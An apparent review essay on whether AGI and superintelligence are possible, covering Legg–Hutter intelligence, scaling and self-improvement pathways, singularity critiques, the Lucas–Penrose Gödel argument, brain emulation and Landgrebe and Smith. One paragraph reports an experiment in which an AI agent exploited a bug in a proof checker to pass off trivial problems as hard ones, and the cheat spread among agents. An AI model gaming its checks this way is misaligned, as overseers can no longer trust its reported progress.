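Imagine a world with only three tasks, whose complexities are 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their weights are then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

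| Agent | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 | Score on task 3 | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in the hardest task | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.525 |
| Specialist in the easy tasks | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

The generalist easily beats the agent that is perfect at the hardest task and useless at the rest, as it should on a measure of general intelligence. But it loses to an agent that has mastered the two simplest tasks and cannot do the third at all. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises the general objection that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

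Genewein and colleagues also point out that the score depends on the reference computer, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. If a different computer swapped the complexities of tasks 1 and 3, the specialist in the hardest task would rise from 0.125 to 0.5 without having changed, and the generalist would stay at 0.525. They accept that the choice of computer may matter in practice. Theorists often dismiss the problem because translating between two computers adds at most a fixed number of bits, but ten extra bits change a task's weight by a factor of 1,024.

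*The Relativity of AGI* called claims of AGI ill-posed unless they specify a distribution of tasks. Legg and Hutter do specify one, but it favours tasks that short programs can describe, which people have no particular reason to care about.

Hutter devised AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about its world and gives simpler ones more weight. It updates those weights after each observation, then picks the action with the best expected long-term reward across all the hypotheses. It will not get the highest score in every environment, but no other agent has a better weighted average. Genewein and colleagues call this limit universal AI. Its guarantee covers the real world only if a computer could simulate all physical processes, an assumption that most scientists accept but Roger Penrose disputes.

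Nobody can build AIXI or calculate a Legg–Hutter score. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces the problem to K, the length of the shortest program that produces an environment. Finding that program would require knowing which shorter candidates ever finish running, and no general method can determine that. Programs can approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but the straightforward versions need enormous increases in it for modest gains.

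Genewein and colleagues infer from the theory that intelligence is a continuum with no special point at the human level. This is reasonable, and it counts against the assumption that machines must level off near human ability. But the theory can't be used to place a person, an AGI or an ASI on the continuum, since nobody can compute their scores, or to determine how hard it is to move up it.

### Four pathways and seven frictions

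The report's four pathways from AGI to superintelligence are more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithms, large groups of AIs working together, and AI that improves AI. These pathways can run in parallel and reinforce one another.

Scaling is the only one with a long enough record to extrapolate. Each year, computing per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold annual growth in "effective compute". Ten years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. How much this would improve AI's abilities is much less certain. If each further step in ability needs ten times as much computing as the last, tenfold growth would produce one step a year, without accelerating.

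New algorithms might get more out of the same resources, but by their nature nobody can forecast them.

Because an AGI is a program, its owners could run millions of copies at high speed. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to see how that would not amount to superintelligence, even if no single system ever rose above the human level. But their definition of AGI, taken literally, requires only median human ability, and a million people of median ability would not necessarily match ten thousand physicists at physics. Identical copies might also all make the same mistakes, and Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a group of similar AIs gains from cooperating. Live Science reported in September 2026 that a group of about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. But a proof is unusually easy to check,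 and the standard for ASI covers nearly every kind of work.

The fourth pathway, recursive self-improvement, is Good's intelligence explosion in modern terms. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways it could happen. AIs could write better code and design better chips for their successors. They could produce proofs, tools and other data for later systems to learn from, much as people build on textbooks. Or they could specialise, and reinvest the resources this saves in further specialisation. Weak versions of self-improvement already exist, since AI helps write research code and design chips.

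Better AI speeds up research, but further improvements become harder to find, and whether the loop explodes depends on which effect is stronger. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes a year. If the effects balance, each later doubling also takes a year and growth is exponential. If the speedup is strong enough that each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the doublings take 12 months, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, which add up to 24 months, by which point ability would in theory be infinite. This is hyperbolic growth, the mathematical meaning of "singularity". If the growing difficulty is stronger and each doubling takes twice as long as the last, the fourth finishes only after 15 years. In real systems, limits on resources generally bend such curves into an S shape, and nobody knows where the bend would come for AI.

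Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions that could slow or stop progress, along with what might offset each.

| Friction | What might offset it |
|---|---|
| Good training data run out | Simulations and data that AIs generate themselves |
| Money, chips and energy cannot keep up | Revenue from AI and greater efficiency |
| Today's kind of neural network is not enough | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
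| Research gets harder as the easy discoveries are used up | Very large numbers of artificial researchers |
| Systems trained on human concepts cannot form new ones | Learning directly from the world, or sheer numbers |
| Nobody can score general ability above the human level | Tests that AIs create, or open-ended scientific goals |
| Governments or the public slow AI deliberately | Economic and military competition |

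Genewein and colleagues' answer to the worry that research gets harder is only half convincing. They cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years and costs a great deal, whereas if effective compute grew tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same money after little more than a year. But researchers also need experiments. Large training runs compete for the same computers, and cleverer designers don't make a chip factory faster to build. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge these limits but conclude that the growing difficulty of research is perhaps only a minor friction.

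The problem of scoring gets less public attention than the shortage of data, but it may be more serious for self-improvement, because a system that cannot tell better from worse cannot reliably improve itself. In one experiment they describe, a group of AI agents was proving mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference when one of them found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, and the checker scored the cheats' work as excellent progress. Some agents denounced the cheating and organised a boycott, but they had no power to stop it.

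### Doubts about the third stage and its speed

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that leading philosophers have defended the idea of explosive growth in machine intelligence with growth assumptions they have not adequately supported. According to a *Summary* of the paper, the singularity hypothesis has three parts: artificial agents become able to raise their own general intelligence; their intelligence then grows at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude; and this causes a break in human history.

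Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that the acceleration would be sustained. Repeated self-improvement by an AI does not establish this, because each improvement could be smaller or slower than the last. Steady exponential growth doesn't either, because its growth rate stays constant. In the doubling example, the evidence would have to show that the intervals between doublings are getting shorter and will keep doing so through many further doublings.

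Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad and agree that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. The main disagreement is over the burden of proof. Thorstad wants good evidence before anyone accepts such an ambitious hypothesis, while Genewein and colleagues say that continued acceleration "cannot be ruled out" and that people should prepare for it. Both can be right, because a possibility may be worth preparing for even if nobody has shown it to be likely. But "cannot be ruled out" is a very weak claim, and describing pathways to superintelligence is not the same as predicting that anyone will reach it.

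Thorstad's argument also leaves open routes to superintelligence that don't require a singularity, such as decades of ordinary exponential growth or large groups of AIs. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes to the philosophical critics that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable. It maintains that self-improvement could still change AI systems enough, within a short time, to matter for safety, a more modest claim that requires only a few rapid doublings.

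Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), are sceptical for a different reason. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. A hospital, for example, has to retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes before a better diagnostic system makes much difference.

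This argument concerns AI's effects, so it does not show that a superintelligence is impossible or even far off. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with answers that people can verify and on open-ended ones, which bears more directly on the third stage. If that gap persists, machines could outdo whole research fields in mathematics and programming and still not be superintelligent by DeepMind's definition, which requires them to do the same in almost everything else.

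## Turing, Deutsch and Penrose: whether a computer could do what a brain does

Every version of the stage model assumes that a machine can reach the human level. People usually believe this because the brain is a physical object and computers can simulate physical objects, so a computer could do whatever a brain does. Alan Turing answered many of the objections to this idea in 1950, and the physicist David Deutsch stated its main premise precisely in 1985. In the best-known attempt to refute the idea, the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argue that Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result in logic, shows that human mathematicians can do something no computer can.

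### Turing's replies to objections

Turing (1950) predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questioning. He then replied to nine objections, several of which are still common.

One objection came from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, because nobody sees all the consequences of a set of instructions at once. He added that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. The same is true of the people who train today's neural networks.

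Other critics listed things they believed no machine would ever do, such as learn from experience, use words properly or enjoy strawberries and cream. Turing thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which had tiny memories and were each built for one narrow purpose.

A subtler objection is that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers what they should do in every situation. Turing distinguished rules of conduct, such as stopping at red lights, from laws of behaviour, which are the laws of nature as they apply to a human body. A person without a complete set of rules of conduct is still subject to laws of behaviour, and those laws could be very hard to discover by observation. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply from its earlier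 ones. The example shows that an algorithm can exist even when observers have no practical way to recover it from behaviour, which matters a great deal to van Rooij and colleagues' argument about feasibility.

Turing also considered the objection that the nervous system is not digital, because the strength of a nerve impulse varies continuously and a small error in measuring it could make a large difference to what happens next. He compared the brain to a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities. Asked for π, this machine might give a slightly different answer each time. A digital computer could not predict the exact answer, but it could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and a questioner would struggle to tell the two machines apart. In the same way, a computer only has to behave as a brain plausibly might,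 without reproducing exactly what a particular brain would do next.

Turing called an argument based on telepathy "quite a strong one", and he thought the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming. Few scientists would agree today, but the argument, like Penrose's later one, depends on physics that nobody has yet discovered.

Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view. He estimated that the brain stores between 10^10 and 10^15 binary digits and that 10^9 would be enough for the imitation game. He also suggested building a machine like a child's mind and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. These proposals for how to succeed did not establish that success was possible.

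### What the Church–Turing thesis covers

People sometimes try to fill this gap with the Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church put forward independently in 1936. According to the thesis, a Turing machine can carry out every "effective method", meaning any algorithm a person could work through with pencil and paper in a finite number of steps. The evidence for the thesis is strong, because logicians have tried to define effective methods in many ways and every definition has picked out the same set of functions.

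But the thesis is about people calculating by rote. In 1936 a "computer" was usually a person who did sums for a living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* criticizes several philosophers, including Daniel Dennett and Paul and Patricia Churchland, for crediting Turing with the broader result that his machine can do whatever any machine can do. He never proved this. Another device, or a biological organ, might have basic operations that a clerk with a pencil cannot perform.

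One imaginary example is an accelerating Turing machine, which completes each step in half the time of the one before. If the first step takes one second, the machine completes infinitely many steps in two seconds. It could therefore determine whether any given program ever finishes by running it for two seconds and checking whether it had stopped. Turing proved that no ordinary Turing machine can do this for all programs. Whether the laws of physics allow any machine to compute what a Turing machine cannot is an open empirical question. An argument about whether a computer could do what a brain does therefore needs a premise about physics as well as one about computation.

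### Deutsch's physical principle

Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed such a premise, namely that a universal computer operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. "Finite means" implies that only a finite part of the computer is active at each step and that its rules have a finite description. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish the computer from the real system. If the system behaves randomly, the computer must produce the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Physicists now usually call this premise the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, although neither Church nor Turing proposed it.

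An ordinary Turing machine fails this test if classical physics is true, because classical quantities such as position vary continuously. A ball can be in more positions than there are possible inputs to a Turing machine, so the machine can only approximate its motion. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that it could satisfy the principle, given what physicists knew about the forces of nature. It performs some tasks faster than a Turing machine but computes only the same functions. So a brain that relied on ordinary quantum effects would still do nothing uncomputable.

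Deutsch regarded the principle as an empirical claim, like the conservation of energy. No single experiment could refute it, because nobody could test the infinitely many programs that might simulate a puzzling system. But it would fail if a well-tested theory of physics contradicted it. Deutsch saw nothing paradoxical in a physical device that computes what no Turing machine can. Penrose, who soon became the best-known opponent of computational theories of the mind, communicated the paper to the Royal Society.

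### The simulation argument

With Deutsch's principle as its second step, the argument for the possibility of AGI is as follows:

1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system.
3. Therefore, a universal computer can do what a human brain does.

Landgrebe and Smith correctly object that the second step, Deutsch's principle, is an unproven conjecture. They accept the first step, as all materialists should, though someone who believes that an immaterial soul does the thinking will reject it. The conclusion follows if "what a human brain does" means how it responds to its inputs. A simulated calculation gives a real answer, and a simulated diagnosis or joke is also a real one, even though a simulated storm produces no rain. Searle would accept that the computer had told a joke but deny that it understood the joke.

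The argument also works with a much weaker premise than Deutsch's. For AGI, a computer only has to be able to simulate a brain, not every physical system. The simulation can also be imperfect. Brains keep working through fevers, noise and the steady loss of cells, so an approximation whose errors were smaller than these disturbances should think about as well as the original. Its thoughts would soon differ from the original's, but slightly different conditions would also change the thoughts of the original brain. To refute the argument, an opponent therefore has to show that human thought depends on something computers cannot even approximate, not just that computers cannot simulate some exotic physical system.

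The argument doesn't establish how much time or memory a suitable program would need. An ordinary computer may need 2^300 numbers to describe the exact quantum state of just 300 particles with two possible states each, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A program that needed that much memory would be useless, even though it is possible in principle. The argument also shows only that a suitable program exists, not how to find it. Landgrebe and Smith could therefore accept Deutsch's principle and still deny that anyone can obtain the necessary equations and measurements.

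### How far brain emulation has come

Copying a real brain would be the most direct way to put the argument into practice. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation need only match a system's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of detail. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

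A faithful emulation in this sense would be unusually direct evidence for the simulation argument, but AGI does not require one, since a machine could match human abilities by quite different internal means. To make an emulation, researchers have to record a brain's activity while the animal is alive, map the brain's wiring after death (usually from images of extremely thin slices), and build a model that fits both. The table shows roughly how far this work has progressed. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) gives the neuron counts for the worm, the zebrafish and the fruit fly.

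| Animal | Neurons | State of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete wiring map; models reproduce specific behaviours |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brains imaged; people were still correcting the maps in 2025 |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete wiring maps; a brain model controls a simulated body |
| Mouse | About 70 million in the brain | No complete map; a simulation of the cortex with nearly 10 million neurons |
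| Human | About 86 billion in the brain | No complete map; highly simplified simulations approach this size |

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had connected a model of the fruit fly's brain to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the brain model was based on a 2024 *Nature* paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues, and that Eon had not yet released the new part, the connection to the body. The virtual fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) explains that the connections never change with experience, so the fly cannot form a memory. This is a serious omission in a model of intelligence, because general intelligence depends on learning.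 In September 2026 a new map covered the whole central nervous system of a male fly, about 166,700 neurons.

Eon plans to move from emulating a fly brain to emulating a mouse brain, which has 500 times as many neurons, within two years. Researchers have used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse cortex with 26 billion connections, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. They built it from databases of cell types and connections because nobody has yet traced the complete wiring of a mouse brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that doing so could take up to 17 years and that human proofreading alone would cost $7–21 billion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* argues that better microscopy, coloured protein labels and AI tracing could now produce a map in about five years for $100 million. It predicts that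 the first human brain will probably run on a computer within a few decades.

The cost of mapping a brain has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the worm to roughly $100 per neuron for recent zebrafish larvae. At that price, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, so the prediction depends on prices falling much further.

Lack of data is a bigger obstacle to simulating a brain than the number of neurons. Large computer clusters can already run simplified networks approaching the size of a human brain, but nobody has the data to make such a network behave like a particular brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once while picking out every individual spike. Most wiring maps also leave out the molecules that help to determine how strongly one neuron affects another. Researchers do not know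 which biological details matter, and a simulation may have to include hormones, which adjust the activity of whole circuits, and glial cells, which are brain cells other than neurons. Models of the worm *C. elegans* still reproduce only specific behaviours, although it has just 302 neurons and was the first animal with a complete wiring map.

A Stanford project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain would train a model on data that scientists plan to collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes that questions remain about the project's usefulness and feasibility. If the model learned only to match the brain's recorded responses, it would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

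These difficulties show that the argument is far from providing a working machine, but they are not evidence that brains do something uncomputable. A modeller who lacks data would fail even if Deutsch's principle were true.

### The Gödel argument of Lucas and Penrose

Lucas and Penrose claim to have evidence from pure logic that minds are uncomputable. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any formal system S strong enough for basic arithmetic, a sentence G that in effect means "S cannot prove this sentence".

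If S proved G, it would also prove that a proof of G exists, because S is strong enough to check its own proofs. That contradicts G, so S would be inconsistent. If S is consistent, it therefore cannot prove G, and since this is what G means, G is true.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, used this theorem to argue that the mind is not a machine:

1. Suppose that a mathematician is a machine. A machine has a finite number of starting assumptions and types of operation, so the statements of arithmetic it can prove are the theorems of some formal system S.
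2. If S is consistent and strong enough for arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence G that is true but that S cannot prove.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the mathematician is not that machine.

Lucas meant this as a method for refuting any particular machine proposed as a model of the mind. If someone adds G to the machine's axioms, the result is a different machine with a new Gödel sentence, and Lucas can repeat the argument. He maintained that even a machine with a rule for adding infinitely many Gödel sentences would have another that the rule did not add.

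Lucas claimed only that minds are better than machines in one respect, so an AI that proved theorems no human could prove would not refute him. For the same reason, his argument is a weaker objection to AGI than it first appears. A machine that matched people at medicine, law, conversation and nearly all of mathematics would have roughly the breadth and level of human ability, even if it could never prove one peculiar sentence about itself.

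### Replies to the argument

Most critics attack the claim that the mathematician can see that G is true. Gödel's theorem shows only that *if* S is consistent, then G is true. A standard system S can prove this conditional statement too. To assert G itself, the mathematician has to know that S is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if the mathematician's reasoning is S, the mathematician cannot prove that S is consistent either.

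The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* reviews several answers Lucas gave. He pointed out that people can prove a system consistent by reasoning from outside it, as the logician Gerhard Gentzen did for arithmetic. But he acknowledged that somebody then has to know that the outside reasoning is consistent, and it is unclear how people could step outside their own minds. Lucas also suggested that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. Even if we do, the assumption could be false, and a machine could make the same assumption about itself.

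The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a related problem. To construct a Gödel sentence for a system, someone has to understand the system in detail. A formal system that captured a human mind might be too complicated for any human to understand that well. We might then be machines that cannot identify their own Gödel sentences. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help. Even with their help, he would still have to know that the system was consistent.

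Human error raises another difficulty, because Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems and people contradict themselves. Lucas replied that our inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". When we notice a contradiction, we drop one of the conflicting beliefs, whereas in classical logic an inconsistent system can prove any statement. This is a reasonable description of people, but it does not distinguish them from machines, because a program can also make guesses, notice a contradiction and withdraw one of the claims that led to it. Turing had pointed out in 1950 that a machine that drew conclusions from experience, as scientists do, would sometimes be wrong. The statements such a machine makes over its lifetime need not be the theorems of a consistent formal system, even though it follows its program exactly.

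Another reply is that the same argument works against people. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he does not, it is true, and everybody except Lucas can say so without contradiction. Nobody would conclude from this that other people have a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

Turing had anticipated this too. He accepted that for any machine there is a question it must answer wrongly or not at all, but pointed out that nobody had proved that human minds are free of such limits. He also thought that outdoing one machine in this way is only a "petty triumph", because another machine could answer the same question. For example, G is unprovable in S, but a machine that has G as an axiom can prove it in one line.

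These replies are enough to defeat Lucas's argument, and most logicians who have written about it agree. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, rejects both Lucas's and Penrose's versions and agrees with Gödel that the theorems alone do not show that the mind is not a machine. *A Note on the Lucas Argument* calls Lucas's argument "a thoroughly dead horse". In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas believed that Gödel privately favoured the first option, but even if he did, the theorems do not prove it.

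### Penrose's second attempt

Penrose's version in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) was close to Lucas's and open to many of the same replies. *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) contains a new one, which starts from a mathematician who supposes that some formal system F captures all of her reasoning:

1. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it never leads her to a false conclusion. So F is sound.
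2. She adds to F the statement that she is F, and calls the enlarged system F′. On her supposition this statement is true, so F′ is sound too.
3. She can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But she reached it using only her own reasoning and the supposition that she is F, which is all that F′ contains. So F′ can prove it after all, which is a contradiction.
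6. Therefore no formal system captures her reasoning.

The philosopher David Chalmers thinks the weakest point is her claim to know that she is sound. He argues that this claim by itself leads to a contradiction. If so, the contradiction in step 5 gives her no reason to conclude that she is not F, since she could give up her belief in her own soundness instead.

There are also historical reasons to doubt that mathematicians are sound. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the mistake until Percy Heawood did in 1890. Penrose argues that such errors are correctable and that only "unassailable" truths count. The computer scientist Drew McDermott, who raised the example, objected that Penrose never made clear what "unassailable" means. Kempe's proof presumably seemed unassailable to the people who accepted it. If only statements that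 nobody will ever refute count as unassailable, mathematicians are sound by definition but cannot be certain which of their beliefs qualify.

### Non-computable physics in the brain

Penrose thinks that human reasoning is not computable and that the brain is a physical object, so he concludes that some of the physics in the brain is not computable either. He therefore accepts the simulation argument's claim that the brain is physical but denies that a computer can simulate it.

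Ordinary quantum mechanics would not be enough, because Deutsch's quantum computer cannot compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. Penrose therefore proposes a change to quantum theory. In the usual account, a particle can be in a combination of several states, and a measurement yields one of them at random. In Penrose's theory, such combinations collapse by themselves, and the outcome is neither random nor determined by an algorithm. The encyclopedia article *Penrose–Lucas argument* describes the outcome as depending on a "non-computable" influence in the geometry of space and time at the smallest possible scale. Penrose suggests that the brain uses this process in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells.

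The main physical difficulty for Penrose's theory is that the brain is warm and wet. Quantum combinations are fragile, and contact with surrounding molecules quickly destroys them, a process called decoherence. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the relevant combinations would survive in the brain for between 10^−20 and 10^−13 seconds. The processes that matter for thought, such as the firing of neurons, take between about a thousandth and a tenth of a second. Supporters of the theory have disputed the assumptions behind the figures for microtubules, but even the longest of Tegmark's survival times would have to be ten billion times longer to match the fastest of these processes.

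The neuroscientist Stanley Klein had made similar criticisms in the 1990s. He also noted that Penrose had conceded that the firing of neurons is a classical process, which severely limits how far any quantum effect could spread through the brain. Chalmers doubted that the theory would help explain inner experience even if it were true. Penrose finds it hard to see why computation should give rise to such experience, but it is just as hard to see why quantum processes in microtubules should.

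Someone could believe in quantum effects in the brain without accepting the Gödel argument, but apart from that argument there is little reason to expect the effects to be non-computable. Penrose's theory requires new physics, a brain that can use it, and a way for the result to affect which neurons fire. The case for all three depends largely on the Gödel argument, which most specialists reject.

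If Penrose were right, AGI would be impossible on today's kinds of computer but might still be possible on other machines. Deutsch pointed out that if some physical system behaved in a non-computable way, people could in principle use it to compute things that a Turing machine cannot. If brain cells can exploit non-computable physics, Penrose's argument does not show that an engineered device could not do the same.

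### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

A theorem from 2025 uses Gödel's and Turing's methods to reach a much more careful conclusion. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the following properties:

- **Accuracy:** the system never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer.
- **Trust:** some group of people assume that the system is accurate.
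- **Human-level reasoning:** the system has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The proof is easiest to follow for a system A that judges whether computer programs always finish. In the simplest version, A itself always finishes and gives the same answer every time. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that runs A on the program's own code. If A answers that the program always finishes, the program loops forever. If A gives any other answer, or none, the program stops immediately.

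If A answered that the program finishes, the program would run for ever and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never gives this answer. But when A doesn't give it, the program stops immediately, so it does finish. Anyone who trusts A can use this reasoning to prove that the program finishes, while A can never give that answer. A is therefore not a human-level reasoner by their definition. Training a new system to handle this program does not solve the problem, because the same construction produces another program that the new system cannot handle.

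The full proof also covers systems that answer at random or do not always finish. In a version with a time limit, for any number of steps T, there is a program that people can briefly prove will not finish within T steps, but an accurate and trusted system must run for almost T steps before it can report this. Panigrahy and Sharan also relax the requirement of perfect accuracy, so that the system's stated probabilities need only be within 0.25 of the true ones. Such a system, if it always finishes, will still decline to judge some program that can be proved to finish with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

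This use of self-reference is sounder than Lucas's because it makes explicit the assumption he needed but could not justify. The human proof works only if A is accurate. People who trusted an inaccurate system would follow the same steps and might reach a false conclusion. People have no special insight into A's accuracy, and the theorem does not require any.

Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not trying to separate human reasoning from all AI, as Lucas and Penrose were. Nor do they claim that people reason better than machines overall. Their theorem concerns the worst case, so an accurate and trusted system could still solve many useful problems. A second AI system that assumed A to be accurate could also replace the person in the proof, since it could write out the same short argument. A fails because the question is about A itself, and any other reasoner, human or artificial, is in a better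 position to answer it.

The theorem therefore does not show that AGI is impossible. People make mistakes, so no human is accurate in Panigrahy and Sharan's sense, and a machine with human abilities would not have to be either. Their standard for human-level reasoning is also far stricter than most definitions of AGI, because a single unsolved problem is enough to fail it. The theorem does matter to people who want a checker that never gives a wrong verdict, for example to certify that other programs will never do anything harmful. Such a checker will be unable to judge some programs that its users could judge.

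## Landgrebe and Smith: the argument from complex systems

The philosopher Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, also believe that AGI is impossible, but their argument does not rely on Gödel. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2022) argue that nobody can make an adequate mathematical model of the human brain and nervous system, so a computer would have no such model to run. Saba (2022), in a review with the same title as the book, called this "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI", meaning AGI. Landgrebe and Smith published a second edition in 2025 and defended the argument again in their October 2026 paper.

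Landgrebe and Smith define AGI fairly generously. A machine qualifies if its intelligence equals that of humans, or if it copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do.

### The premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
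3. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. Therefore, no computer can reproduce general human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can predict from explicit equations. A nuclear reactor, though complicated, is a logic system while it works as designed, and becomes a complex system if it gets out of control. In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Simon (2024) summarises the seven properties Landgrebe and Smith attribute to complex systems.

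| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Evolution | Parts come and go, and new kinds of parts and interactions can appear |
| Element-dependent interactions | Different kinds of parts interact in different ways, as proteins do in a cell |
| Force overlay | Several fundamental forces of physics act at once |
| Non-ergodicity | Averages over many possible states do not predict the path of one system |
| Drivenness | A supply of energy stops the system from settling into equilibrium |
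| Context dependence | The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps changing |
| Chaos | Tiny differences at the start can lead to large differences later |

Landgrebe and Smith think that human beings have all seven properties of complex systems. They call their position "nomological monism", a strict form of materialism, and they accept that natural processes follow laws. They deny only that people can discover the laws and starting conditions of a complex system in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. In their view, a faster computer would not help, because people would still lack an adequate model to run on it.

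The second premise needs the most support. Landgrebe and Smith say that mathematics can capture only regularities, and that this limit probably comes from the biology of human mathematical ability. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that they have not shown a mathematical impossibility. When Turing showed that no program can determine whether every other program will finish, he derived a contradiction from the assumption that one could. Landgrebe and Smith's book contains no comparable proof, and in several places they claim only that no "known" or "existing" mathematics is adequate.

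Landgrebe and Smith answer that the missing mathematics would have to be a greater advance than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz. They add that physicists including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg ruled out such an advance. "We are not holding our breath," Smith said in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022). That is sensible for the next few decades, but it doesn't justify the word "never". Rapaport points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

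### Ergodicity and a losing bet

The most technical part of the case concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. Rolling one fair die 6,000 times and rolling 6,000 fair dice once each both give an average of about 3.5, so dice are ergodic. In symbols, a quantity X is ergodic if

(1/T) ∫ X(t) dt → E[X] as T → ∞

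The left side is the average of X over a single history of length T, and the right side is the average over all possible histories.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite with a bet taken from Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin determines whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. Someone who starts with £100 has four equally likely results after two rounds: £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average is £110.25, but three of the four results are losses.

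The average wealth of all players grows by 5% a round, because ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05. A typical player wins about half the time, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical player therefore loses about 5% a round, since √0.9 is about 0.949. After 100 rounds the average is about 130 times the stake, while the typical player has about 0.5% of the stake left. Only about 14% of players come out ahead, but a few extremely lucky ones pull the average up. Anyone who wins 71 of the 100 rounds, for example, ends up with more than a million times the stake.

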